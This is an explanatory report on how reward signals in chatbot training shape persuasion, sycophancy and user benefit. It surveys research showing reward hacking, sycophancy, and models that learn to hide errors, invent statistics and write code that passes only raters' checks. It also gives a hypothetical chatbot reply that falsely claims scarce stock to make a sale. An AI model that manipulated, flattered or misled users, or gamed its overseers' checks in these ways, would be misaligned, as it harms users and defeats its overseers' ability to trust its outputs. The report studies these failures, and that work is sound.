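# How reward signals in chatbot training shape persuasiveness and helpfulness

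## How a chatbot is trained on a reward, and what persuading and helping mean

A chatbot is a language model that developers have trained further to answer people instead of merely continuing their text. In much of this training, the model writes answers, a scoring system grades them, and the training makes the better-graded kinds of answer more likely. The grades are based on a measurement called the reward signal, which may be a paid rater's choice between two answers, a user's thumbs-up, a click or a purchase. Nearly every signal developers could choose goes up when an answer leaves the user better off, but it can also go up when an answer merely convinces the user.

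### From text predictor to chatbot

Training begins with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The pre-trained model contains a great deal of knowledge but converses badly, because it has not learned what an answer looks like. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models respond to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pre-trained model from Meta, gives George W. Bush's name but then continues with text about the governor of Florida, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives Bush's name and his dates in office, then stops.

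*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training method that later chatbots build on, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, used it to turn the pre-trained model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. OpenAI later said that it trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from slight differences in how it collected the data.

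Forty contractors wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second model, called the reward model, to predict those rankings. The last step involved no further human labelling. The chatbot answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the chatbot to score higher.

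Developers use rankings because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert points out. The reward model then saves labour. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that it stands in for people during training, and that developers can refit it with new human judgments as the chatbot changes.

The contractors preferred the outputs of a small InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. People who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Some of the gains did not depend on taste. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. So training on preferences can make a model more helpful. However, Ouyang and colleagues noted that they had fitted the model to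 the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and they did not claim to have captured human values in general.

### The arithmetic of a preference

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two answers, exp is the exponential function, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.8, then exp(2.0) is 7.39 and exp(0.8) is 2.23, so the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.23), or 77%. Scores of 102.0 and 100.8 would also give 77%, because the prediction depends only on the difference between the scores.

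To fit the scores, developers minimise −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the collected pairs. If the rater picked A, this penalty is 0.26. If the rater picked B, it is 1.46, and training pulls the two scores towards each other. The formula uses only the rater's choice, regardless of whether A won because it was right or because it sounded right, or whether both answers were wrong. It often leaves out even how strongly the rater preferred the winner. Lambert reports that raters in early work at Anthropic marked their choice on an eight-point scale, but the reward model still learned only which answer had won.

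The reinforcement learning step then pursues this objective:

maximise over π: E( r(x, y) ) − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x) )

In this expression, x is a prompt and y is an answer to it. The chatbot in training is π, which assigns a probability to every possible answer, and π₀ is a frozen copy of it from before this stage. E is the average over prompts and the answers that the chatbot writes. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have drifted from those of the frozen copy and is zero when the two are identical. The number β sets how strongly this drift is penalised. Developers include the penalty to limit overoptimisation, which means raising a proxy so far that the thing it stands for stops improving or gets worse.

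Lambert derives the exact solution, which shows how much β matters. The ideal chatbot's probability of giving each answer is the original probability multiplied by exp(r(x, y) / β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. For example, the starting model might write the same two answers, with scores of 2.0 and 0.8, equally often.

- With β = 1, the ideal chatbot picks A over B 77% of the time, which matches the predicted split among raters.
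- With β = 0.5, A outnumbers B by 11 to 1.
- With β = 0.1, the ratio exceeds 160,000 to 1. B has in effect vanished, although nearly a quarter of raters would have chosen it.

Real training runs only approach this solution, but the calculation shows how a behavior that earns a moderately higher reward than the alternatives can become what the chatbot does almost every time.

Developers can use several algorithms to train a chatbot on a reward. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which InstructGPT used, makes tokens more likely when they do better than a learned forecast and less likely when they do worse, and it limits how much a single update can change the model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) replaces the forecast with a group average, sampling several answers to one prompt and comparing each answer's score with the average. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate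 reward model and trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, widening the gap in probability between them relative to the starting model. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes DPO as a standard alternative for models whose weights anyone can download. For someone choosing a reward signal, the algorithm probably matters less than the data, which Lambert thinks do most to determine whether training succeeds.

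RLHF is now one of several training stages. In some recipes from 2026, developers train specialist models and then merge their skills into one model. Developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether a maths answer is correct or an instruction has been followed exactly. But no program can check which laptop a particular person should buy, so the reward for questions like that still has to come from someone's reaction.

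The preferences used to train a reward model can also come from behavior, such as clicks. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) at Meta compared ads that differed only in their text and marked the version with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by the number of times the ad was shown) as preferred. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to these pairs and ran PPO with one penalty for drift and another for length. The mathematics is the same as with raters' preferences, although a click on an ad is a very different kind of evidence from a contractor's considered ranking.

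### Persuasion, manipulation, sycophancy and benefit

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses the word in much the same broad sense and separates fair persuasion, which it calls rational, from manipulation. Rational persuasion offers facts, reasons and evidence, and it succeeds only if these survive the listener's own scrutiny. Manipulation gets around that scrutiny by deceiving or pressuring the listener, or by exploiting a weakness. Coercion falls outside both categories because it removes options by force.

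Deception is the clearest case of manipulation, since it creates a false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists familiar forms of pressure, including nagging, guilt trips, and threats to sulk or withdraw one's friendship. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) gives an example of exploiting weaknesses, in which emotional framing sways a judgment without addressing the merits of the argument.

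Experts do not agree on how to distinguish manipulation from legitimate influence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influence without the person's full awareness or understanding, and concedes that the distinction is hard to draw. Awareness seems a doubtful test on its own, because a person can notice nagging and still give in to it. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as deliberate subversion of someone's reasoning, but when training has reinforced a sales trick because it scored well, there may be no one who meant to use it. A definition based on how the influence works avoids the question of what the chatbot or its developer intended.

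The DeepMind study also separates two harms. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to decide for themselves, and manipulation always causes it. Outcome harm occurs only if the manipulation succeeds and the resulting belief or action is bad for the person. Someone tricked into a purchase that turns out well has suffered process harm but not outcome harm, so measuring only outcomes would miss the manipulation.

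Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It may involve no persuasion. If a chatbot warmly endorses a user's mistaken plan, the user has not changed their mind, yet may well rate the conversation highly. Lambert traces part of the problem to preference data that give too much weight to supportiveness or confidence and too little to accuracy.

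Ouyang and colleagues use helpfulness to mean helping users solve their task, which a rater can try to judge from the text of an answer. User benefit, a stricter standard, is how much better off the user is after acting on the answer, judged with full information. Nobody has full information when the answer appears, so every reward signal is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of user benefit.

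### One question and three answers

Suppose a user writes that their three-year-old laptop dies after two hours unplugged, and asks which new one to buy for under $900. The laptop is otherwise sound, and a $90 battery would fix it.

A persuasive and helpful reply suggests replacing the battery, gives the price, explains how to check the battery's condition in the laptop's settings, and recommends a new laptop in case the old one is also too slow. The user runs the check, finds that the battery has worn out, and spends $90 on a replacement.

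In a reply that is only persuasive, a chatbot recommends an $880 laptop, warns that old batteries can fail without notice, and falsely claims that the shop has just two left at this price. The user buys one that evening.

In a helpful but unconvincing reply, the chatbot says that battery wear may be a factor and that the battery may be replaceable, depending on the model, and refers the user to the manufacturer's documentation. This is all true and points towards the right decision, but the user wanted to know what to do, so they ignore it and order a new laptop anyway.

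In the last case the advice was sound, but the user gained nothing from it. Persuasiveness is therefore part of what makes an answer useful, and a developer who penalised every answer that changed someone's mind would penalise the best of these replies. But the false claim about stock also changes minds, and a rater who cannot check the shop's stock may well find that reply more decisive than the vague one. If the false reply earned the 1.2-point lead from the earlier calculation, training with a low β would make the chatbot much more likely to give it. The false claim would be manipulation even if the user had needed a new laptop and the $880 model had been a good choice.

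### The signals on offer

The main options differ in who produces them and in how long after the answer they arrive.

| Reward signal | Who produces it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' preferences | Paid contractors, or an AI model standing in for them, comparing answers | Before release, and again between rounds of training |
| Live ratings | Users who press thumbs up or down, or choose between two answers | Just after reading the answer |
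| Continued use | Users, through what they do next: writing again, closing the tab, coming back | Seconds to weeks later |
| Measured belief change | Study participants who state their view before and after a conversation | At the end of the conversation |
| Clicks | People who see a link or an ad | Within moments of seeing it |
| Purchases | Buyers, through the seller's records | Minutes to weeks later |
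| Later outcomes | Users in follow-up surveys, or records such as returns and repairs | Days to months later |

Some of these were not originally training signals. Akbulut and colleagues measured belief change to evaluate a model. Participants rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100, talked with the model for at least five turns, and then rated their view again. A developer could train a model on the difference between the two ratings. Clicks often stand in for purchases. Jiang and colleagues would have preferred to measure purchases and similar actions, but these were too rare to give a stable measurement.

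In the laptop example, the rating, the click and the purchase can all be recorded before the user learns that a $90 battery would have been enough. A follow-up some weeks later could reveal this if it included the right question. But many users will not reply by then, and users' opinions of the laptop will depend on much besides the chatbot's answer.

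## Checking what a reward signal measures and what it misses

A score that arrives too early is only one way a reward signal can miss user benefit. A developer can ask five questions about any signal before training on it. The table gives the answers for the laptop example, assuming the chatbot belongs to a shop that sells laptops.

| Question | A rater compares two answers | The shop records a purchase |
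|---|---|---|
| Who scores? | A contractor who does not need a laptop | The customer, by paying |
| What can they see? | The text, but neither the shop's stock nor the old battery | The text and the product page, but not the stock |
| When do they score? | Minutes after reading | Usually before using the new laptop |
| Who gains from a high score? | The developer, who gets a chatbot that people prefer | The shop, even if a $90 battery would have been enough |
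| Can the chatbot change the scorer? | Yes, through what it claims in the answer | Yes, throughout the conversation |

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chatbot whose reward combines a preference model with several models that predict users' behavior. The preference model is the main component because the behavioral data remain noisy even after heavy filtering. A developer would have to check the two parts separately, because people who compare answers and users who carry on chatting see different things at different times.

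Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on simulated users' ratings. Their paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gives several reasons why real users' feedback can mislead. Users may like answers that confirm their views, or approve of advice before its harm appears. They may not see what the chatbot did in the background, such as a failed attempt to book a flight. A few may rate dishonestly to encourage harmful behavior.

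The last question in the table matters most when the reward is a change in the scorer. For example, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which a model's reward was the shift in its listener's belief.

### What selecting for appeal does to benefit

The following calculation is the author's own illustration and not the result of an experiment. Suppose that a chatbot's possible answers differ in user benefit b and in appeal a, meaning how convincing or pleasing the answer is. Both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and the correlation between them is ρ. The scorer responds to both:

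r = b + k·a

Here r is the reward and k is the weight on appeal. In best-of-n selection, the chatbot writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward.

The reward has variance 1 + k² + 2kρ, and its covariance with benefit is 1 + kρ. For normal variables, an answer with reward r therefore has an expected benefit of r(1 + kρ) / (1 + k² + 2kρ). The expected reward of the best answer is m√(1 + k² + 2kρ), where m is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. Combining the two gives:

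expected benefit = m(1 + kρ) / √(1 + k² + 2kρ)

For n = 16, m is 1.77. An answer picked at random has an expected benefit of 0.

| Weight on appeal (k) | Correlation (ρ) | Expected benefit, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 1.77 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.43 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.79 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −0.22 |

In the last row, the selected answer is slightly worse for the user than a random one, although its appeal is 1.53 standard deviations above average. Its reward is 2.85 above average, so a developer who watched only the reward would think the selection had worked very well.

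The square root is positive, so the sign of the result depends on 1 + kρ. Selection does harm when kρ is below −1, which requires k to be greater than 1 because ρ cannot be lower than −1. The scorer must therefore give appeal more weight than benefit, and the two must be negatively correlated. Harm begins when k exceeds 1.67 if ρ = −0.6, and when k exceeds 3.33 if ρ = −0.3. Considering more answers changes the size of the effect but not its direction. With n = 1,000, m is 3.24, and the expected benefit in the last row falls to −0.40.

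The illustration is simplified in several ways. It uses one k and one ρ for every question and every user, so it cannot show a reward that helps most people and harms a few. It selects among answers the chatbot already gives, whereas training can produce new kinds of answers. It also assumes that the scorer's criteria stay fixed whatever the chatbot writes. Finally, its normal distributions give very little probability to answers with wildly mistaken scores.

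Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a more general result that does not assume normal distributions. Weak optimisation makes a trait more common if it covaries positively with the reward among the starting model's answers, and less common if it covaries negatively. If the trait is benefit, the covariance in the illustration is 1 + kρ, which gives the same condition for harm. This suggests that a developer can test a reward signal before training by sampling answers from the starting model, asking well-informed experts to judge how much each would benefit the user, and checking whether benefit and reward rise together.

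A reward signal can pass this test and still lower quality under strong optimisation. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a chatbot produces a good answer (quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a fair one (0.6) 49% of the time and a poor one (0.4) 2% of the time. The reward depends partly on quality and partly on an irrelevant feature that is strongest in the poor answer. The good, fair and poor answers receive rewards of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The correlation between quality and reward is 0.88 across the chatbot's usual answers, yet the poor answer has the highest reward. With best-of-n selection, average quality is 0.74 for n = 1, 0.84 for n = 4, 0.76 for n = 16 and 0.47 for n = 100 (again the author's own arithmetic). At small n, selection mostly picks the good answer over the fair one, but as n grows, the poor answer is more likely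 to be among the samples and therefore to be picked.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under a starting policy, and reward hacking as ending up with a lower true reward than that policy. By this definition, only the last of these results would count as reward hacking. The n = 16 result would not count, although it is already worse than n = 4.

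### Quality that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern in language models. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters because collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimised a chatbot against one of the smaller models and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

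The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising. Two formulas fitted the results, where R is the gain in gold score and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

best-of-n: R = d(u − v·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(u − v·log d)

The constants u and v depend on the method and the reward model. The peak, where the slope is zero, is at d = u/(2v) for best-of-n and at d = exp(u/v − 1) for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

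Training reward models on more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. The KL penalty acted much like stopping training early. It did not raise the gold score the chatbot could reach at a given distance from the starting model, although the researchers cautioned that this might depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues distinguished two main reasons for the gap between the scores. One is random error in the reward model, which wastes part of the optimisation. In the illustration with k = 1 and ρ = 0, for example, only half of any increase in reward is benefit. This error slows improvement but does not reverse it. The other reason, to which they mostly attributed the eventual fall, is that the chatbot starts to produce answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were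 usually better in those data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers after the extra length has stopped helping.

The experiment treated the gold model's labels as the truth, so its curves show how a reward model can differ from its raters' preferences, but not how those preferences can differ from what benefits users. Gao and colleagues noted this second source of error but did not measure it. It may be the larger of the two for a chatbot that might persuade its raters.

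Later researchers have found the same curve with other training methods and worked out when to expect it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that under conditions that best-of-n selection meets, true reward has at most one turning point, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

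Sometimes the measured reward rises without any useful improvement in the answers. In a training run on legal reasoning in *Better Call Reward* (2026), a reward based on surface features of the answers climbed from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward, which depended on correctness, stayed near zero.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimisation a given amount of data can support, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of either the logarithm of the number of comparisons or the permitted KL divergence, whichever was smaller. Optimising further than the data support therefore brings no gain and risks a decline. Collecting more data raises the achievable gain only slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root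 of the logarithm, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by about 40%.

Developers can also move the turning point. In simulations reported in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), retraining the reward model between rounds reduced overoptimisation, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers, after which quality kept improving as n increased. If raters themselves prefer misleading answers, neither method would correct that preference.

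### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters may prefer a misleading answer because they lack the information to recognise it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this case mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, a rater sees some observations, forms a belief about what happened, and scores the result by its expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF then trains the chatbot to make events look good to the rater, which is the same as making them good only if the rater's beliefs are accurate enough.

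The analysis defines two ways for this to go wrong, both relative to the behavior that would truly be best:

- Deceptive inflation means that the rater overestimates the results by more on average, and the behavior looks better to the rater.
- Overjustification means that the rater underestimates the results by less on average, but the results are truly worse, because the chatbot has spent too much on making a good impression.

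Lang and colleagues proved that if events fully determine the observations, any worse behavior that RLHF selects over the truly best one must show at least one of these faults. Neither definition refers to an intention to deceive.

In two examples, an assistant installs software and a rater judges it by reading a log. In the first, the assistant can suppress error messages. If an installation fails and the log shows no error, the rater may think the assistant never attempted it, which looks better than a visible failure. Training therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors unless the rater is suspicious enough. In the second, a successful installation normally leaves no message. An overly suspicious rater assumes the assistant skipped the step, so the assistant learns to produce a long log, even though the rater would prefer not to read one.

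In the laptop example, the false claim that only two laptops are left is deceptive inflation if the rater cannot check the stock. A reply would be overjustification if it buried the advice to replace the battery under a page of specifications to impress a sceptical rater.

A developer could try to correct for what raters cannot see by building raters' beliefs into the reward model. In four simulated cases where standard RLHF had failed, this method produced the best behavior in three, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the assistant kept hiding errors. A successful installation left the same log whether or not the assistant had suppressed errors, so no amount of feedback could show how the rater felt about the suppression. The method also requires the developer to know what raters believe, which is hard to learn about real people. Giving raters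 the missing information, such as the stock list, is probably simpler, at least for a sample of answers.

### Rewards that the chatbot can change

More information does not solve the problem if the chatbot can change what the scorer wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning to people whose preferences change. In its main example, a system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob objects at first and scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. If the reward is the sum of the scores he gives at each exposure, the total is zero after two exposures and positive from the third.

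The result depends on which Bob does the scoring:

- His scores at each moment make it worthwhile to convert him, given enough time. Carroll and colleagues compare this to recommender systems that train on clicks.
- His final view makes it worthwhile to convert him even if there is only one step. They compare ordinary RLHF for chatbots to this case, because raters judge an answer after reading it.
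- His initial view protects him if he starts out opposed to conspiracy theories. If he starts out as a believer, it keeps him one, even if he would later have changed his mind.

Changing how far ahead the system plans does not reliably help. A longer horizon gives the system time to benefit from changing people, as it does with Bob. But a short horizon can encourage clickbait, which attracts clicks immediately but loses the user's trust later. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each one either risked undesirable influence or was too cautious. The most careful objective permits only behavior that every possible version of the person would consider at least as good as the system doing nothing, so in Bob's case the system can only do nothing.

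Forbidding a chatbot from influencing users at all would also rule out good advice, but a developer can record whether the reward uses the user's judgment from before the conversation, immediately after it, or after they have lived with the decision. The chatbot's words are most likely to have shaped the judgment made immediately after the conversation.

### When a biased reward still helps

A flawed reward can still be useful. In the illustration, selection raised benefit by 0.79 standard deviations even when appeal counted as much as benefit and conflicted with it fairly strongly. Optimising against the smaller, imperfect reward models that Gao and colleagues used also raised the gold score at first, then lowered it.

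*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes when training on an imperfect reward can keep increasing the benefit to users. It treats the reward as the true benefit plus an error. If the benefit and the error are independent and light-tailed, meaning that extreme values are very rare, and the benefit has no upper limit, then the benefit can keep growing as the developer relaxes the KL penalty for departing from the starting model. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are more common, some chatbots can earn an enormous reward while staying close to the starting model and helping users no more than that model does.

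Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed, which is reassuring. But they thought that error and benefit are probably not independent in practice. An error that comes from appeal is independent of benefit only if appeal is unrelated to benefit. The type of signal may also matter, since a reward equal to the value of each sale could be heavy-tailed if a few orders are huge. A capped reward avoids the extreme case that Kwa and colleagues describe, but it would not stop a chatbot from making many small, unnecessary sales.

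Some errors in a reward signal can speed up learning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, simulated training in which the best answer was worth 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all others −1. When the mediocre answer was much more common than the best one at the start, training with these accurate scores got stuck on the mediocre answer for a long time. Wrongly scoring the mediocre answer at −1 led training straight to the best answer. Errors usually made little difference when they affected answers that the chatbot almost never gave or that scored below its average.

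It is hard to judge a reward model by how often it agrees with raters. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy at ranking answers and the improvement it produced stayed below 0.4, and was sometimes negative. Adjusting the accuracy measure to ignore harmless errors usually strengthened the correlation, but it remained weak.

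A reward that works for one chatbot may fail for a more capable one. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) observe that most known examples of reward hacking are benign. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed reward for outcomes will cause a catastrophe, while one with suitably limited capabilities will produce valuable results. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found about the same amount of overoptimisation in chatbots with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. But they compared only two sizes, and thought neither model could actively manipulate its reward model. A developer who reuses a reward signal for a stronger chatbot should therefore compare reward with benefit again, using the new chatbot's answers.

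## Using raters' preferences: agreement and convincing errors

The standard reward signal comes from paid raters, or AI judges used in their place, who compare two answers and pick the better one. They may favour the answer that agrees with the user, and they may approve an answer whose errors are hard to spot. Researchers have found both problems in experiments, although some of the best-known results come from old models or flawed set-ups.

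### What raters' choices reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to make its chatbots more helpful. GPT-4 labelled how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and assertiveness. The researchers estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with the other features held constant. Their statistical model correctly predicted 71.3% of new choices, about the same share as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

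Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors that raters would prefer an answer, though not always the best. Raters were also more likely to prefer truthful answers. No feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, so raters favored agreement only slightly.

The same researchers tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 misconceptions and compared three replies to a user who stated one of them: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a convincing endorsement of the mistake. The endorsement was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. It scored higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored lower than the explained correction, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored higher 45% of the time.

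The 95% figure comes from an uneven comparison between polished endorsements of misconceptions and curt corrections. As with the vague advice about the laptop battery, a true answer does badly when it gives the reader little reason to accept it. When crowd workers compared the endorsements with corrections that included explanations, they usually preferred the truth, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They had no internet access, so they could not check the claims.

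### How a slight lean becomes a habit

Suppose that some users state a false belief, and that the starting chatbot agrees with them 30% of the time. Raters who compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one pick the agreeing answer 56% of the time, a lean about as large as the strongest effects in Anthropic's data. Training then amplifies this lean in three steps:

1. Raters' choices enter the data at odds of 56 to 44.
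2. The Bradley-Terry formula converts these odds into a difference in score. Agreeing answers score 0.24 higher, because the natural logarithm of 56/44 is 0.24.
3. Reinforcement learning multiplies the chatbot's odds of agreeing by exp(0.24/β), where β is the weight of the penalty for departing from the starting model.

| Penalty weight (β) | Share of answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
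| Before training | 30% |
| 1 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 41% |
| 0.1 | 83% |
| 0.05 | 98% |

The raters' slight preference is the same in every row. Training can also reduce sycophancy. By the same calculation, if raters picked the correcting answer 56% of the time, training with β = 0.1 would reduce agreement from 30% to about 4%.

The example gives all agreeing answers one score and all correcting answers another, but in practice scores vary within each group. The covariance condition that Shapira and colleagues proved then compares averages. Weak optimisation increases sycophancy if the starting model's agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than its correcting answers to the same prompts.

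The researchers traced this difference back to raters' choices with a measure of bias:

B = average of log( P(agreeing answer wins) / P(correcting answer wins) )

The average covers pairs with one answer of each kind. If raters' preferences fit the Bradley-Terry formula, agreeing answers have the higher average reward exactly when B is positive. Otherwise, B has to exceed a margin that depends on the size of the errors in the fit.

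Because B averages log-odds, a few strong preferences against false agreement can outweigh many mild preferences for it. Suppose raters pick the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth. B is then −0.11, so weak optimisation would reduce sycophancy.

The effect of a biased reward also depends on the starting model. If the model almost always corrects a given mistake, training has few agreeing answers to amplify, so the bias changes little. But under strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can increase sycophancy even if correcting answers score better on average, just as the rare poor answer was selected at large n in the earlier example.

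Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion or an objection to a correct answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers, which the reward models scored. Agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n selection made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. A chatbot trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than its starting model.

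So the reward models favoured correction on most prompts, which a developer would miss by looking only at the overall rise. But the researchers told the model which side to take, and its answers may score differently when it isn't told. A developer who repeats the test should also sample answers without such instructions.

Claude 2's reward model also had mixed effects. Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model, which made the selected answers less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work that the user liked. Since the starting models and training methods differed, the reward model alone cannot explain either result.

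Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may prefer agreement because it feels supportive or because they share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions are an important cause, bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. They therefore conjecture, but did not test, that using separate raters would produce a less sycophantic chatbot. The crowd workers in the misconception study were already separate from the supposed user and still made mistakes on hard questions, so separate raters would probably also need better information.

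### Errors that raters approve

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to catch. In a reading task, a chatbot chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote code to solve a problem.

Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer to a reading question, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. The students could run the code and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

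The researchers used three rewards in training. For the reading task, they used one reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences from a public website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, to imitate how the students checked programs.

| Reward during training | Change in approval | Raters' errors, before and after | Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after |
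|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the chatbots' accuracy barely changed. Lack of effort does not explain the raters' extra errors, since the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests.

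After RLHF, the chatbot was better at defending wrong answers to the reading questions. It had sometimes argued for both options before, but now it kept to one and supported it with invented statistics or selective quotations. Its programs also became more tangled and harder to read. In one example, a program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but failed the first test a student tried. The program written after RLHF passed only 26.8% of the full set but passed every test the student wrote.

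The reading results are weaker evidence than they look. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the training code and found that it cut the passages to fewer than 500 tokens. In about 86–88% of cases, the remaining text had too little information to answer the question. The reward models saw no passage. The chatbot therefore usually could not learn the right answer, and the reward models could only judge whether an argument sounded good.

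Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model, giving the full passages to both the chatbot and the reward model. They also used a newer chatbot, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. When they removed the passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. Most of the improvement therefore came from access to the passages, but it is unclear whether it mattered more to give them to the chatbot or to the reward model. Chandna and colleagues reran the training in only one of the three settings and did not repeat the tests with human raters.

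In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, Wen and colleagues argued that cutting text is common where computing power is limited, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters cannot check a long source in a few minutes. The second argument has some merit, since a rater with three minutes may get little more information from the passage than a reward model that is not given it. But the original paper did not mention either limitation and presented the set-up as ordinary RLHF.

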